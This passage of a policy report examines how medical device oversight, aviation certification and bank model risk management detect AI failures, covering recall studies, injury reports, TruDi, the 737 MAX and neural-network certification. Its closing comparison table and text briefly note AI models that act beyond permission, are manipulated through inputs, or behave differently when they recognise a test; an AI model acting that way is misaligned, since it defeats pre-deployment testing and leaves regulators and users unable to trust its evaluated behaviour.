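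The bigger problem is that a rise in misses can go unnoticed. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the software finds only 80% of bleeds on its images, then among 200 bleeds a year the misses rise from 16 to 40. The 24 extra misses look no different from the 16 expected from the label. To detect the increase, someone has to count the misses against the final diagnoses, which no reporting rule requires.

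Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device's estimates are far too high, but no single prediction counts as a malfunction, because an 80% chance allows for some healthy patients. According to Citeline's *MHRA Issues Guidance On Recognizing And Reporting Medtech Software Adverse Events*, Britain's device regulator has warned manufacturers that software incidents may not be obvious and that most of the harm is indirect.

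### Recalls

In device law a recall often means a repair, so the manufacturer of a faulty program may send out a corrected version without taking anything back. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them (6.3%). They counted a recall once for each device it covered, so there were fewer than 182 separate faults. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to functions that were slow or stopped working. By the end of the study 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

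Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the figure that Lee and colleagues cite for 510(k) devices in general. Even so, nearly 97% of the AI devices had no recall in their first year. Many of the AI devices were also cleared recently, which raises the share of early recalls even if AI has nothing to do with it. If a device was cleared in early 2024, for example, any recall by November of that year had to be an early one.

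Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. For devices made by companies listed on a stock exchange, the odds were 5.9 times as high (2.4 to 14.6). Listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls.

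Validation could plausibly prevent recalls, because a company that tests its product on patients can find faults before selling it, but an association like this can't establish that it does. Listed companies probably sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault, and the study did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too soon. That may be right, but their data would look much the same if large companies were better at detecting and announcing faults. Reported validation is also an imperfect measure, since public summaries leave out much of what the FDA receives.

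A later study makes the link between recalls and validation look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices until August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43. The raw recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. But the rate was also 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware, against 2.1% for standalone programs. A scanner with an AI feature has motors, cables and a power supply that can fail, and a recall for any of these counts as the recall of an AI device.

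Once Ren and colleagues allowed for this and other differences, the gap shrank. For a typical radiology device with both hardware and software, and no safety reports against it, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges, 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%, overlap almost entirely. Ren and colleagues still describe missing information about clinical studies as one of the most significant factors, but they accepted an association if it had an 80% probability of being real, a lower threshold than most medical research uses. The two studies also aren't independent, because they cover largely the same devices.

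A hospital or regulator could sensibly watch a device more closely because it lacks validation. The evidence does not show how many recalls a validation requirement would have prevented.

### Injury and malfunction reports

Babic and colleagues linked 943 MAUDE reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 cleared AI devices. Of these, 857 described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths. Nearly two-thirds of the reports concerned two types of product: a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app (275).

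In one analysis, fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports on AI devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the analysis's own breakdown, in which the four most-reported product types account for 82%. Even at 82%, the reports are heavily concentrated, so statements about "AI device reports" largely describe a few products.

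These products are not necessarily worse than others. As Babic and colleagues point out, their manufacturers may just report problems more diligently, and nobody knows how often people used each product. Many of the glucose monitor reports trace back to user error, such as using an expired test strip. In both reports of a death, the family or the manufacturer indicated that the device was not to blame. One injury report concerned a heart-scan analysis that wrongly gave a patient the all-clear, but the manufacturer found that a human analyst had made the mistake. By contrast, a hospital monitoring platform had only two reports, but according to both, it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill someone.

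All 943 reports lacked the event's location, 32% lacked its date, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22% lacked the date and 13% lacked the occupation. Location matters especially for AI, because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another, as the Epic sepsis model did. Babic and colleagues conclude that the reports support few reliable inferences, if any, about the safety of the AI itself.

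Other researchers have found similarly few reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 reports, including one death, for 36 devices, about 5% of those examined. Ren and colleagues matched MAUDE reports to 52 of their 903 devices, or 6%. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that only 215 of 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019 had product codes for software sold without hardware.

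This research repeatedly finds problems in how people use AI devices rather than in the algorithm. Babic and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that user errors and the ways people applied the devices in practice were particularly likely to cause harm. In the data that Ren and colleagues collected, problems of use were the most common kind, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices. Tests on stored images, the usual evidence for clearance, would not reveal such problems because nobody is using the device on a patient.

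### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021, about three years after its launch. A Reuters investigation, reprinted by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared the FDA reports from before and after the change.

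| | Before AI (about three years) | After AI (late 2021 to November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the FDA | 7 malfunctions and 1 injury | At least 100 malfunctions and adverse events |
| People reportedly injured | 1 | At least 10 |

Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It said no credible evidence showed a causal link between the injuries and TruDi or its AI.

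Integra is right about the limits of injury reports. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that the reports alone cannot establish how common an event is or what caused it. Reports about TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. If surgeons also used it nine times as often, the risk per operation may not have changed, but Reuters had no figures on use. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations that led to strokes, so these two cases are not independent evidence about the software.

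According to Acclarent, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon has chosen. Showing where an instrument is could be a separate function that worked the same way before 2021, in which case many of the alleged errors might have nothing to do with machine learning. But a company may change several things at once when it updates a product, and if the AI misidentifies the anatomy, a correctly tracked instrument could appear to be in the wrong place.

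The device could still be at fault, and an increase of this size is a good reason to investigate. Integra should be able to do so by comparing the number of incidents per operation under each software version and checking the stored data from operations that went wrong. Its statement that no credible evidence exists would be more convincing if it had published such a comparison.

Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Some of those 115 may not have been about AI, and some of the others may have involved AI errors without mentioning software, like the invented report on the missed bleed.

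Manufacturers may also dispute reports that their devices failed. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It blamed some of the other reports on how data was displayed but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions.

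### Safe devices or missed failures

A reasonable explanation for there being so few recalls and injury reports is that little goes wrong. Many AI devices only measure something or reorder a queue, and a professional looks at the same image afterwards and can correct a mistake. Manufacturers break the law if they hide a serious injury. Lee and colleagues also estimate that about 92% of AI devices remain free of recalls five years after clearance.

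The best evidence against that reading comes from recalled devices. Ren and colleagues searched both MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. They found no matching MAUDE report for 29 of the 43 recalled devices, and nothing in either source for 22. The search may have missed some reports that used a different product name, and some manufacturers may have found the fault themselves before it hurt anyone, as a good quality system should allow. Even so, about half of the devices had a fault that led to a recall but no report or notice that the search could find.

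Reports are informative when they exist. Manufacturers had recalled 27% of the devices with a report or notice, compared with 2.7% of those without. Part of this difference is circular, since a European notice may announce the same correction as the recall. Even vague reports can be a warning. Of the 18 devices with a problem coded as "insufficient information", half had already been recalled or were recalled later. So a regulator has good reason to act on a cluster of reports, but the absence of reports is little reassurance.

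The reporting system also has faults that affect every kind of device. Manufacturers filed only 71% of reports on time in a study of about 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022, according to MedTech Dive. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late ones. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) covers a newer study of summary reports, which combine several events. The FDA said it had ended one such programme in 2019 but kept allowing the practice through unpublished exemptions. In 57% of these reports the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use, and errors in 11% hid nearly 12,000 events.

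The FDA has fewer people to notice patterns in recalls and injury reports. Current and former staff told Reuters that one of the agency's main units for assessing AI lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in 2025. The health department replied that the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

Outcome studies could settle the question, but there are hardly any. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices. Researchers had evaluated three of the devices for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

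A more direct test would measure how much MAUDE misses. Several hospitals could compare a device's outputs with the final diagnoses for a year, identify the errors that harmed patients and check how many reached the FDA. An empty record for a similar device would be fairly reassuring if 40 out of 50 had been reported, but would mean almost nothing if only two had. The University of Michigan did the first half of this when it tested Epic's sepsis model. But that isn't a clean test of MAUDE, because Epic had not put the model through clearance and hospitals may not have thought of it as a device.

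The thin record of recalls and injury reports is not evidence that AI devices don't discriminate, which is one of the main concerns of AI laws. Babic and colleagues note that the reporting categories cannot show whether a device makes more errors for patients of a particular age, sex or ethnicity. Colorado's 2024 act would have required firms to tell the attorney general about discrimination they discovered, but it exempted FDA-cleared devices. The lack of discrimination reports in MAUDE would not justify that exemption, because the database was never designed to collect them.

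Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter on major changes to their training data and to the conditions in which people use the device, and on checks of whether similar patients get similar results. They also propose that regulators ask for results by demographic group. This would record some patterns that individual reports miss. However, a manufacturer can only report changes it knows about, and a hospital may not tell it about a new scanner.

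The alternative is *active surveillance*, which means searching routine health records for device failures. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) calls this essential and treats MAUDE as a useful supplement. The FDA has taken a step in that direction. In November 2026 the head of ECRI, a nonprofit, said the agency had contracted it to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI has also opened its own problem-reporting network to AI and has begun to receive reports. It was still looking for hospitals to join the evaluation work and gave no timetable. Those hospitals could help most by recording how many patients each device assessed and what the patients' eventual diagnoses were, because MAUDE contains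 neither.

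## How aviation certification handles software that learns

Aviation authorities settle most safety questions before an aircraft carries passengers, because one failure can kill several hundred people. For software, they mainly check how the manufacturer developed it. This has worked well for conventional programs, but it depends on a chain of reasoning from written requirements to lines of code, which a trained neural network lacks.

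### From hazard to assurance level

The manufacturer first lists how each function of the aircraft could fail and classifies each failure by its worst likely effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be and the *assurance level* of any software involved, meaning how rigorously the manufacturer must develop it.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level |
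|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew barely able to cope | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | D |

(Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety.)

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation that regulators made decades ago. Airliners then had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. If about 100 different system failures could destroy an aircraft, each must occur no more than once per billion hours to keep the total at that level. Regulators also reject any design in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe.

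Engineers can show that hardware meets such a target. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Running the same program on two computers does not protect against a mistake in the program, because both computers will produce the same error when they receive the same inputs.

### Three billion hours

The obvious alternative is to run the software for a long time and count the failures. If it fails with probability *p* in any hour, its chance of surviving *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*). That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if testers see no failures in *n* hours, they can be 95% confident that

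failure rate < 3/*n* per hour

The same rule limited what 1,000 test conversations could prove about the bank's customer-service agent. To lower the bound to one failure per billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and any significant change to the program would arguably restart the count.

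Regulators therefore ask for evidence that the manufacturer developed the software with a rigour that matches the hazard, rather than for a measured failure rate. A Level A program has gone through a more demanding process than a Level C program, but nobody has shown that it fails less often than once in a billion hours, and the authorities do not assign it a failure rate.

### What DO-178C demands

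DO-178C describes the process. An international committee completed the standard in 2011, and both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it. A manufacturer has to meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the central demand at Level A, which is traceability in both directions. Each system requirement must lead to detailed software requirements, then to code and tests, and each piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts against the manufacturer even if it works perfectly, because nobody has decided what it is supposed to do.

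*Structural coverage* analysis checks which parts of the code the tests exercise. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, so code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false, and at Level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's result.

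Panels on the wing help an aircraft slow down after landing. The software might raise them if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has either pulled a lever or selected reverse thrust. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition affects the result. If the programmer had left out the check on the wheels, a test with the wheels in the air would reveal the mistake.

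Zietsman also explains that evidence must support the particular objective for which the manufacturer cites it and must pass review by someone other than its author. Under a companion standard, DO-330, a manufacturer that changes a software tool it uses in certification must analyse the effects and requalify the tool accordingly. If only the environment in which the tool runs changes, the manufacturer must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. Bank guidance leaves far more of this to the bank's judgement.

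### Where a neural network breaks the chain

A neural network that finds the runway in pictures from a camera in the aircraft's nose may run on only a few hundred lines of code. Those lines multiply numbers, add them up and pass the results on, and engineers can trace each line to a requirement to do exactly that. But the same lines could run a network that looks for cats. The network finds runways because training has adjusted perhaps several million numerical weights to fit example pictures, and no engineer can link any one of those weights to a requirement.

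Test coverage also loses its meaning for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Their employers, Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, would all like to sell such systems, which makes their account of the problem somewhat more credible.

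Even for a small network, that one test establishes little. A network with five inputs and a single layer of 50 simple neurons, each either on or off, can divide the possible inputs into as many as 2.4 million regions and apply a different formula in each. A single test tries one point in one region, but it could still produce a perfect coverage report.

A network that the manufacturer has trained and then frozen will normally give the same answer to the same picture every time, and Bezzecchi and colleagues rightly say that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Zietsman partly blames randomness, because an AI system may give different outputs for the same input, but that is true of many chatbots and not normally of a frozen network. The difficulty is that nobody has specified what the network should do for every picture the camera might take, and engineers cannot read its behaviour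 from the weights. A frozen network can therefore give repeatable answers and still miss every runway with fresh snow on it.

More testing helps, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that no finite set of tests can certify a network over a large range of inputs. One alternative is formal verification, in which a program proves mathematically that a network obeys a rule for every input in a given range. Researchers used a tool called Reluplex to prove ten such properties for early networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than any number of test flights, but someone must be able to write the rule mathematically. This is possible for "If another aircraft is near and directly ahead, do not advise flying straight on" because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody has a comparable mathematical definition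 of how a runway looks in an image with millions of pixels.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* aims to explain why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. The people who wrote and applied the older rules were among the first to say that those rules did not fit. Banking and device regulators have been less direct about whether their own older rules fit AI.

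### Europe's proposal

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, as a draft for public comment. EASA presents it as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which do not apply directly to aircraft.

Article 108 of the AI Act obliges the Commission to take those requirements into account in aviation rules. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108*, this duty applies only to AI that serves as a safety component. The original article covered rules on aircraft design, air traffic services and drones, and the July 2026 amendment added other areas, including flight operations and aerodromes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reports that a recital describes the extension as a "technical correction" that leaves aviation's own authorities and procedures unchanged.

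Article 108 refers only to the requirements for the AI system itself, such as data quality, logs, human oversight and accuracy. It does not mention the AI Act's rules on quality management, monitoring after sale or incident reports, all of which the Commission must write into machinery law. The omission probably matters less in aviation than elsewhere, because aviation law already has extensive rules on all three.

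NPA 2025-07 sorts systems by how they share work with people. The examples below come from 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-regulation site.

| Level | What the AI does | Example | In the proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gives people better information | Weather radar enhanced by AI | Yes |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Suggesting a better route | Yes |
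| 2A | Acts under direction | Adjusting the autopilot under supervision | Yes |
| 2B | Collaborates, with human oversight | Handling several air traffic control tasks | Yes |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | A flight with nobody supervising in real time | No |

The level describes only how much authority the system has, and the manufacturer classifies its hazards separately. Both affect how much evidence EASA would want. A Level 1 display could still be dangerous if it showed the runway in the wrong place to a pilot landing in fog.

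In place of traceable code, EASA would rely on *learning assurance*, which means planned checks on the data, the training and the finished model. For the runway finder, the manufacturer would first define the *operational design domain*, the range of cameras, runway types, weather and approach angles with which the network is meant to work. It would then collect pictures that represent those conditions, document their sources and keep the test pictures separate from the training pictures. After training, it would have to quantify how well the network performs on new pictures and show that small disturbances such as glare do not change the output. Finally, it would transfer the network to the aircraft's computer and show that it performed no worse there. Ordinary software standards still apply to the code that runs the network.

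EASA also wants *explainability* for the engineers who check the network and the pilots who use it, and recorded data for accident investigators. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that updates would have to go through a controlled, documented process, with no learning during operation.

The demand for representative data is the most ambitious and most difficult part of the proposal. EASA wants evidence that no safety gaps remain in the operating domain and, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking each one for data and stable behaviour. If the manufacturer divides five relevant conditions into ten ranges each, there are 100,000 boxes to fill. With ten conditions there are ten billion, many of them combinations that no aircraft has ever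 met, such as heavy snow with a low sun on a short runway.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds another gap in EASA's guidance, which offers only limited help in turning assumptions about how the whole aircraft will operate into specific evidence about the network inside it. In ordinary software, traceability links the two.

The rule of three also limits what tests of the network can show. If the network found the runway in 30,000 independent approaches without a miss, its true miss rate would probably be below 1 in 10,000. To show a rate below 1 in 10 million, the manufacturer would need 30 million such approaches. Successive video frames would not count as separate tests, because a network that recognises a runway in one frame will nearly always recognise it a thirtieth of a second later.

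These difficulties explain most of what the proposal leaves out. According to 120magl, it excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in use, and some combinations of AI techniques if they have a high safety impact. It also excludes AI tools that verify other systems, unless a person independently checks the results. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a stricter starting position, in which EASA would not accept learned components at either of the top two assurance levels. Under that position, a manufacturer also would not get a lower level just because the network was a small part of a larger system.

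The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that regulators must certify AI "to the same standards as any other system" and that black boxes are unsuitable. That could mean applying DO-178C as written, which would keep out nearly all neural networks. If it means requiring the same level of safety, EASA agrees, but someone must then decide what evidence is as good as traceable code.

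NPA 2025-07 also has little force on its own. It contains general specifications, and a second proposal is supposed to connect them to the rules that manufacturers, airlines and air traffic services must follow. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists seventeen sets of rules that may need changing. AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would come in 2026. In September, EASA (2026) described its AI work to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities and listed the first proposal but did not mention a second. It also listed a new draft of its *concept paper*, the technical guidance behind the rules, which EASA (2026) had released in June. The draft extends to Level 3 systems and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Until the rulemaking is complete, EASA handles early applications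 through special conditions for each project.

### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA has written no general rules for learned software. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours using existing procedures unless they are clearly inadequate, and favours starting with small, low-risk projects. The agency also distinguishes *learned* AI, which the manufacturer has trained and frozen, from *learning* AI, which keeps adapting in use. It will begin with learned AI.

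Where existing methods do not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins replaced a slow conventional calculation with a small neural network. It gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. The function was rated Level D because it only advises a pilot, who can ignore it.

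This precedent was an easy case because the old calculation gave correct answers against which Collins could presumably check the network, and a poor recommendation mostly wastes fuel. The runway finder has no existing program to check it against. Issue papers also usually stay between the FAA and the applicant, so other manufacturers and the public learn less from each case than they would from a published rule.

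A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is writing a standard that both authorities could accept, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its completion date has been repeatedly postponed. An older version of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of 31 December 2025, but in August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting they were aiming for June 2026. By October 2026, *WG-114* still listed a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, with a supporting document and an analysis of reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

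According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only Levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. That boundary is consistent with the amount of testing required. A manufacturer with a fleet or a good simulator might manage the 3,000 failure-free hours needed to support the rate for a minor failure, or the 300,000 for a major one, but supporting the rate for a hazardous failure would take 30 million.

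EASA mainly fears that the draft will arrive too late for its rulemaking. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how the manufacturer develops a network and says too little about the finished network. It wants evidence about the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and how completely the data cover the range of valid inputs. This is a striking position for an agency that has for decades trusted software because of its development process, but it is sensible. A careful process is good evidence about code only when it connects each requirement to the code, and a team can follow every step in developing a network and still not know what the network has learned.

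Neither approach yet covers much of what happens after approval. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for the operating phase is vague or leaves the work to developers and operators. If an airport installs new runway lights, for example, someone must notice that the network is now receiving images unlike those in its training data.

### The 737 MAX: a test without AI

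The most serious recent failure of aviation certification involved conventional software that followed fixed rules. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. The crashes show what can go wrong in the steps before anyone writes code, and learned software has to pass through the same steps.

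MCAS did what its requirements specified, and investigators did not blame the crashes on a programming error. A perfect trace from requirements to code would therefore not have prevented them. The first problem was the hazard assessment, in which Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. A major failure is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours, which a fleet of 350 airliners flying eight hours a day accumulates every 36 days.

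The classification also made a weak design acceptable. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of its nose to the airflow, but MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesia's accident investigators found that relying on a single sensor met the certification requirements because Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond and had not fully reviewed the warnings they would face. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single faults would have prohibited the design.

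Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface, but had not simulated the other effects of a faulty sensor. In the real flights, the control column shook and warnings about speed and altitude appeared at the same time. A US House committee later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic".

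During development Boeing also raised the furthest MCAS could move the tail surface in a single movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this, but that key certification engineers did not. Part of the reason was that the FAA had delegated most of the MAX certification work to Boeing employees, as US law allows. An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing's documents had not presented MCAS as one complete function, and that separate groups had received information about it in fragments.

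After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. (Investigators disagree about how much the crew's actions contributed in Ethiopia, but not about the false sensor reading or the part MCAS played.)

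Regulators and Congress then corrected the regime publicly, at great cost to Boeing. Regulators grounded the aircraft in the United States for about twenty months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once per event, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation and on assumptions about pilots. The public records of bank supervision and medical device oversight contain no account of how an approval went wrong that is nearly as detailed.

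Regulators are admitting learned software first where a pilot can catch its mistakes. That is reasonable, but the low hazard class, and hence the lighter evidence, depends on the assumption that the pilot will catch them. This is worrying because a pilot may be slow to doubt the runway finder after it has been right on 9,999 approaches. EASA recognises this and warned the Asia-Pacific authorities that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The 737 MAX accidents suggest that manufacturers should have to test the assumption with ordinary pilots, and with all the alarms that the failure would set off.

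### An almost empty record

Aviation has a strong system for reporting smaller problems. In the EU, pilots, engineers and controllers must report safety occurrences within 72 hours, and national authorities send the reports to a central database that is mostly closed to the public. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential, voluntary system and publishes the reports without names. People who report their own mistakes have some protection from punishment, which encourages them to be candid.

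These reports contain very little evidence about how learned software performs in flight. The standard international categories describe events, such as loss of control or a system malfunction, and none is specific to AI. A missed runway might therefore be recorded as a malfunction or as pilot error, with no sign of the software's role, as with the missed bleed in the hospital. But the main reason for the gap is that hardly any learned software performs a safety-critical function in certified aircraft. Autopilots and the collision-warning systems on airliners follow rules that engineers wrote. In September 2026 EASA still described AI that assists aircrew as something the industry was exploring.

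Defenders of the regime can fairly call this scarcity a success. Authorities could not establish that neural networks were safe enough for critical functions, so they did not approve them, and the networks were not tested on passengers. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model before its first large outside test, but an aircraft manufacturer could not have put a comparable product in charge of a landing. The authorities have also explained their refusal, citing obstacles such as the missing link between requirements and behaviour, and are working on ways to remove them.

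This is a good argument for requiring approval in advance, but a weaker one for the claim that aviation authorities already know how to assess AI, because rejecting a system takes less knowledge than deciding which version to accept. Their record with learned software consists mostly of refusals and a few low-risk projects, so a legislature that accepted FAA certification in place of an AI law would be relying more on the FAA's caution than on its experience.

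Refusing to approve software that learns can also cause harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect such software to help helicopter crews find casualties and spot obstacles in poor visibility, and EASA says that some AI can reduce risks that conventional methods cannot. If so, people may die in accidents that a banned system would have prevented, and occurrence reports will not show that it would have prevented them. Nobody knows how great this harm is, and commercial pressure to find out will grow. Mitchell, head of training at a flying school, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 systems before 2035.

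Refusing approval also works only where approval is required. Many small drones already use neural networks to avoid obstacles, and in the EU most of them need no design certificate. On an airliner, the manufacturer's own hazard assessment largely determines how closely anyone examines a function. If a manufacturer wrongly rated the effects of a learned system's failure as minor, the system would be assigned Level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage and the FAA has already accepted a neural network.

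## AI failures that none of the three regimes was built to find

Banks compare forecasts with repayments, device makers can agree limits on updates in advance, and aviation authorities refuse critical software they cannot trace. Each of these checks catches some AI failures well. The table compares the three regimes on the nine failure modes introduced earlier and a tenth, behaving differently under test. "Caught" means a normal step in the regime should reveal the failure, "partly caught" means some step might, and "not looked for" means no step is meant to reveal it. The ratings are judgements about the rules and procedures of late 2026, and a diligent examiner can always go further than these require.

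| Failure mode | Bank model risk management | Medical device oversight | Aviation certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased outcomes | Not looked for: a matter for fair-lending law | Partly caught: some makers report results by group | Not looked for: seldom relevant |
| Unexplained decisions | Partly caught: validators study the model, but customers learn little | Partly caught: labels describe the product, not each result | Caught: untraceable code stays out of critical functions |
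| Loss of accuracy over time | Caught: monitoring and comparison with repayments | Partly caught: depends on someone reporting harm | Partly caught: occurrence reports have no category for AI |
| Change after approval | Partly caught: small retrainings slip through | Partly caught: without a change plan, the maker decides what matters | Caught: significant design changes need approval |
| Fabricated output | Not looked for: generative AI is out of scope | Not looked for: the FDA has not settled on a method | Not looked for: conventional flight software writes no prose |
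| Manipulation through inputs | Partly caught: extreme values, not hidden instructions | Partly caught: security review covers intrusion | Partly caught: security review covers intrusion |
| Actions beyond permission | Not looked for: agentic AI is out of scope | Partly caught: intended use limits the product's role | Partly caught: hazard analysis covers unwanted activation |
| Over-reliance by human users | Partly caught: feedback from users | Partly caught: labels tell users to check | Partly caught: some simulator tests with pilots |
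| Many firms failing together | Not looked for: each bank checks its own models | Partly caught: a recall reaches every user of one product | Partly caught: an order can ground every aircraft of a type |
| Different behaviour under test | Not looked for: validators treat test results as typical | Not looked for: reviewers rely on the maker's tests | Not looked for: the authorities have approved no comparable software |

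The regimes do best on accuracy and change, where somebody can measure a product's answers or compare a new version with an old one. They do worst on failures that conventional software, such as a scorecard or an autopilot, hardly ever produced, like inventing a contract clause or sending unwanted emails. The aviation column looks strongest partly because the authorities keep most learned software out, and several of its ratings would fall if they approved a language model for the cockpit. Some current models behave differently when they seem to recognise a test, which weakens any regime that relies on testing before use.

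### Five assumptions behind the gaps

Regulators built all three regimes for products that have one purpose and stay the same until somebody changes them. Such a product gives answers that someone can mark right or wrong, and it leaves a person or a fixed program to act on them. Its failures are independent of failures in other firms' products. These assumptions suited scorecards and scan readers, but all of them are doubtful for general-purpose models.

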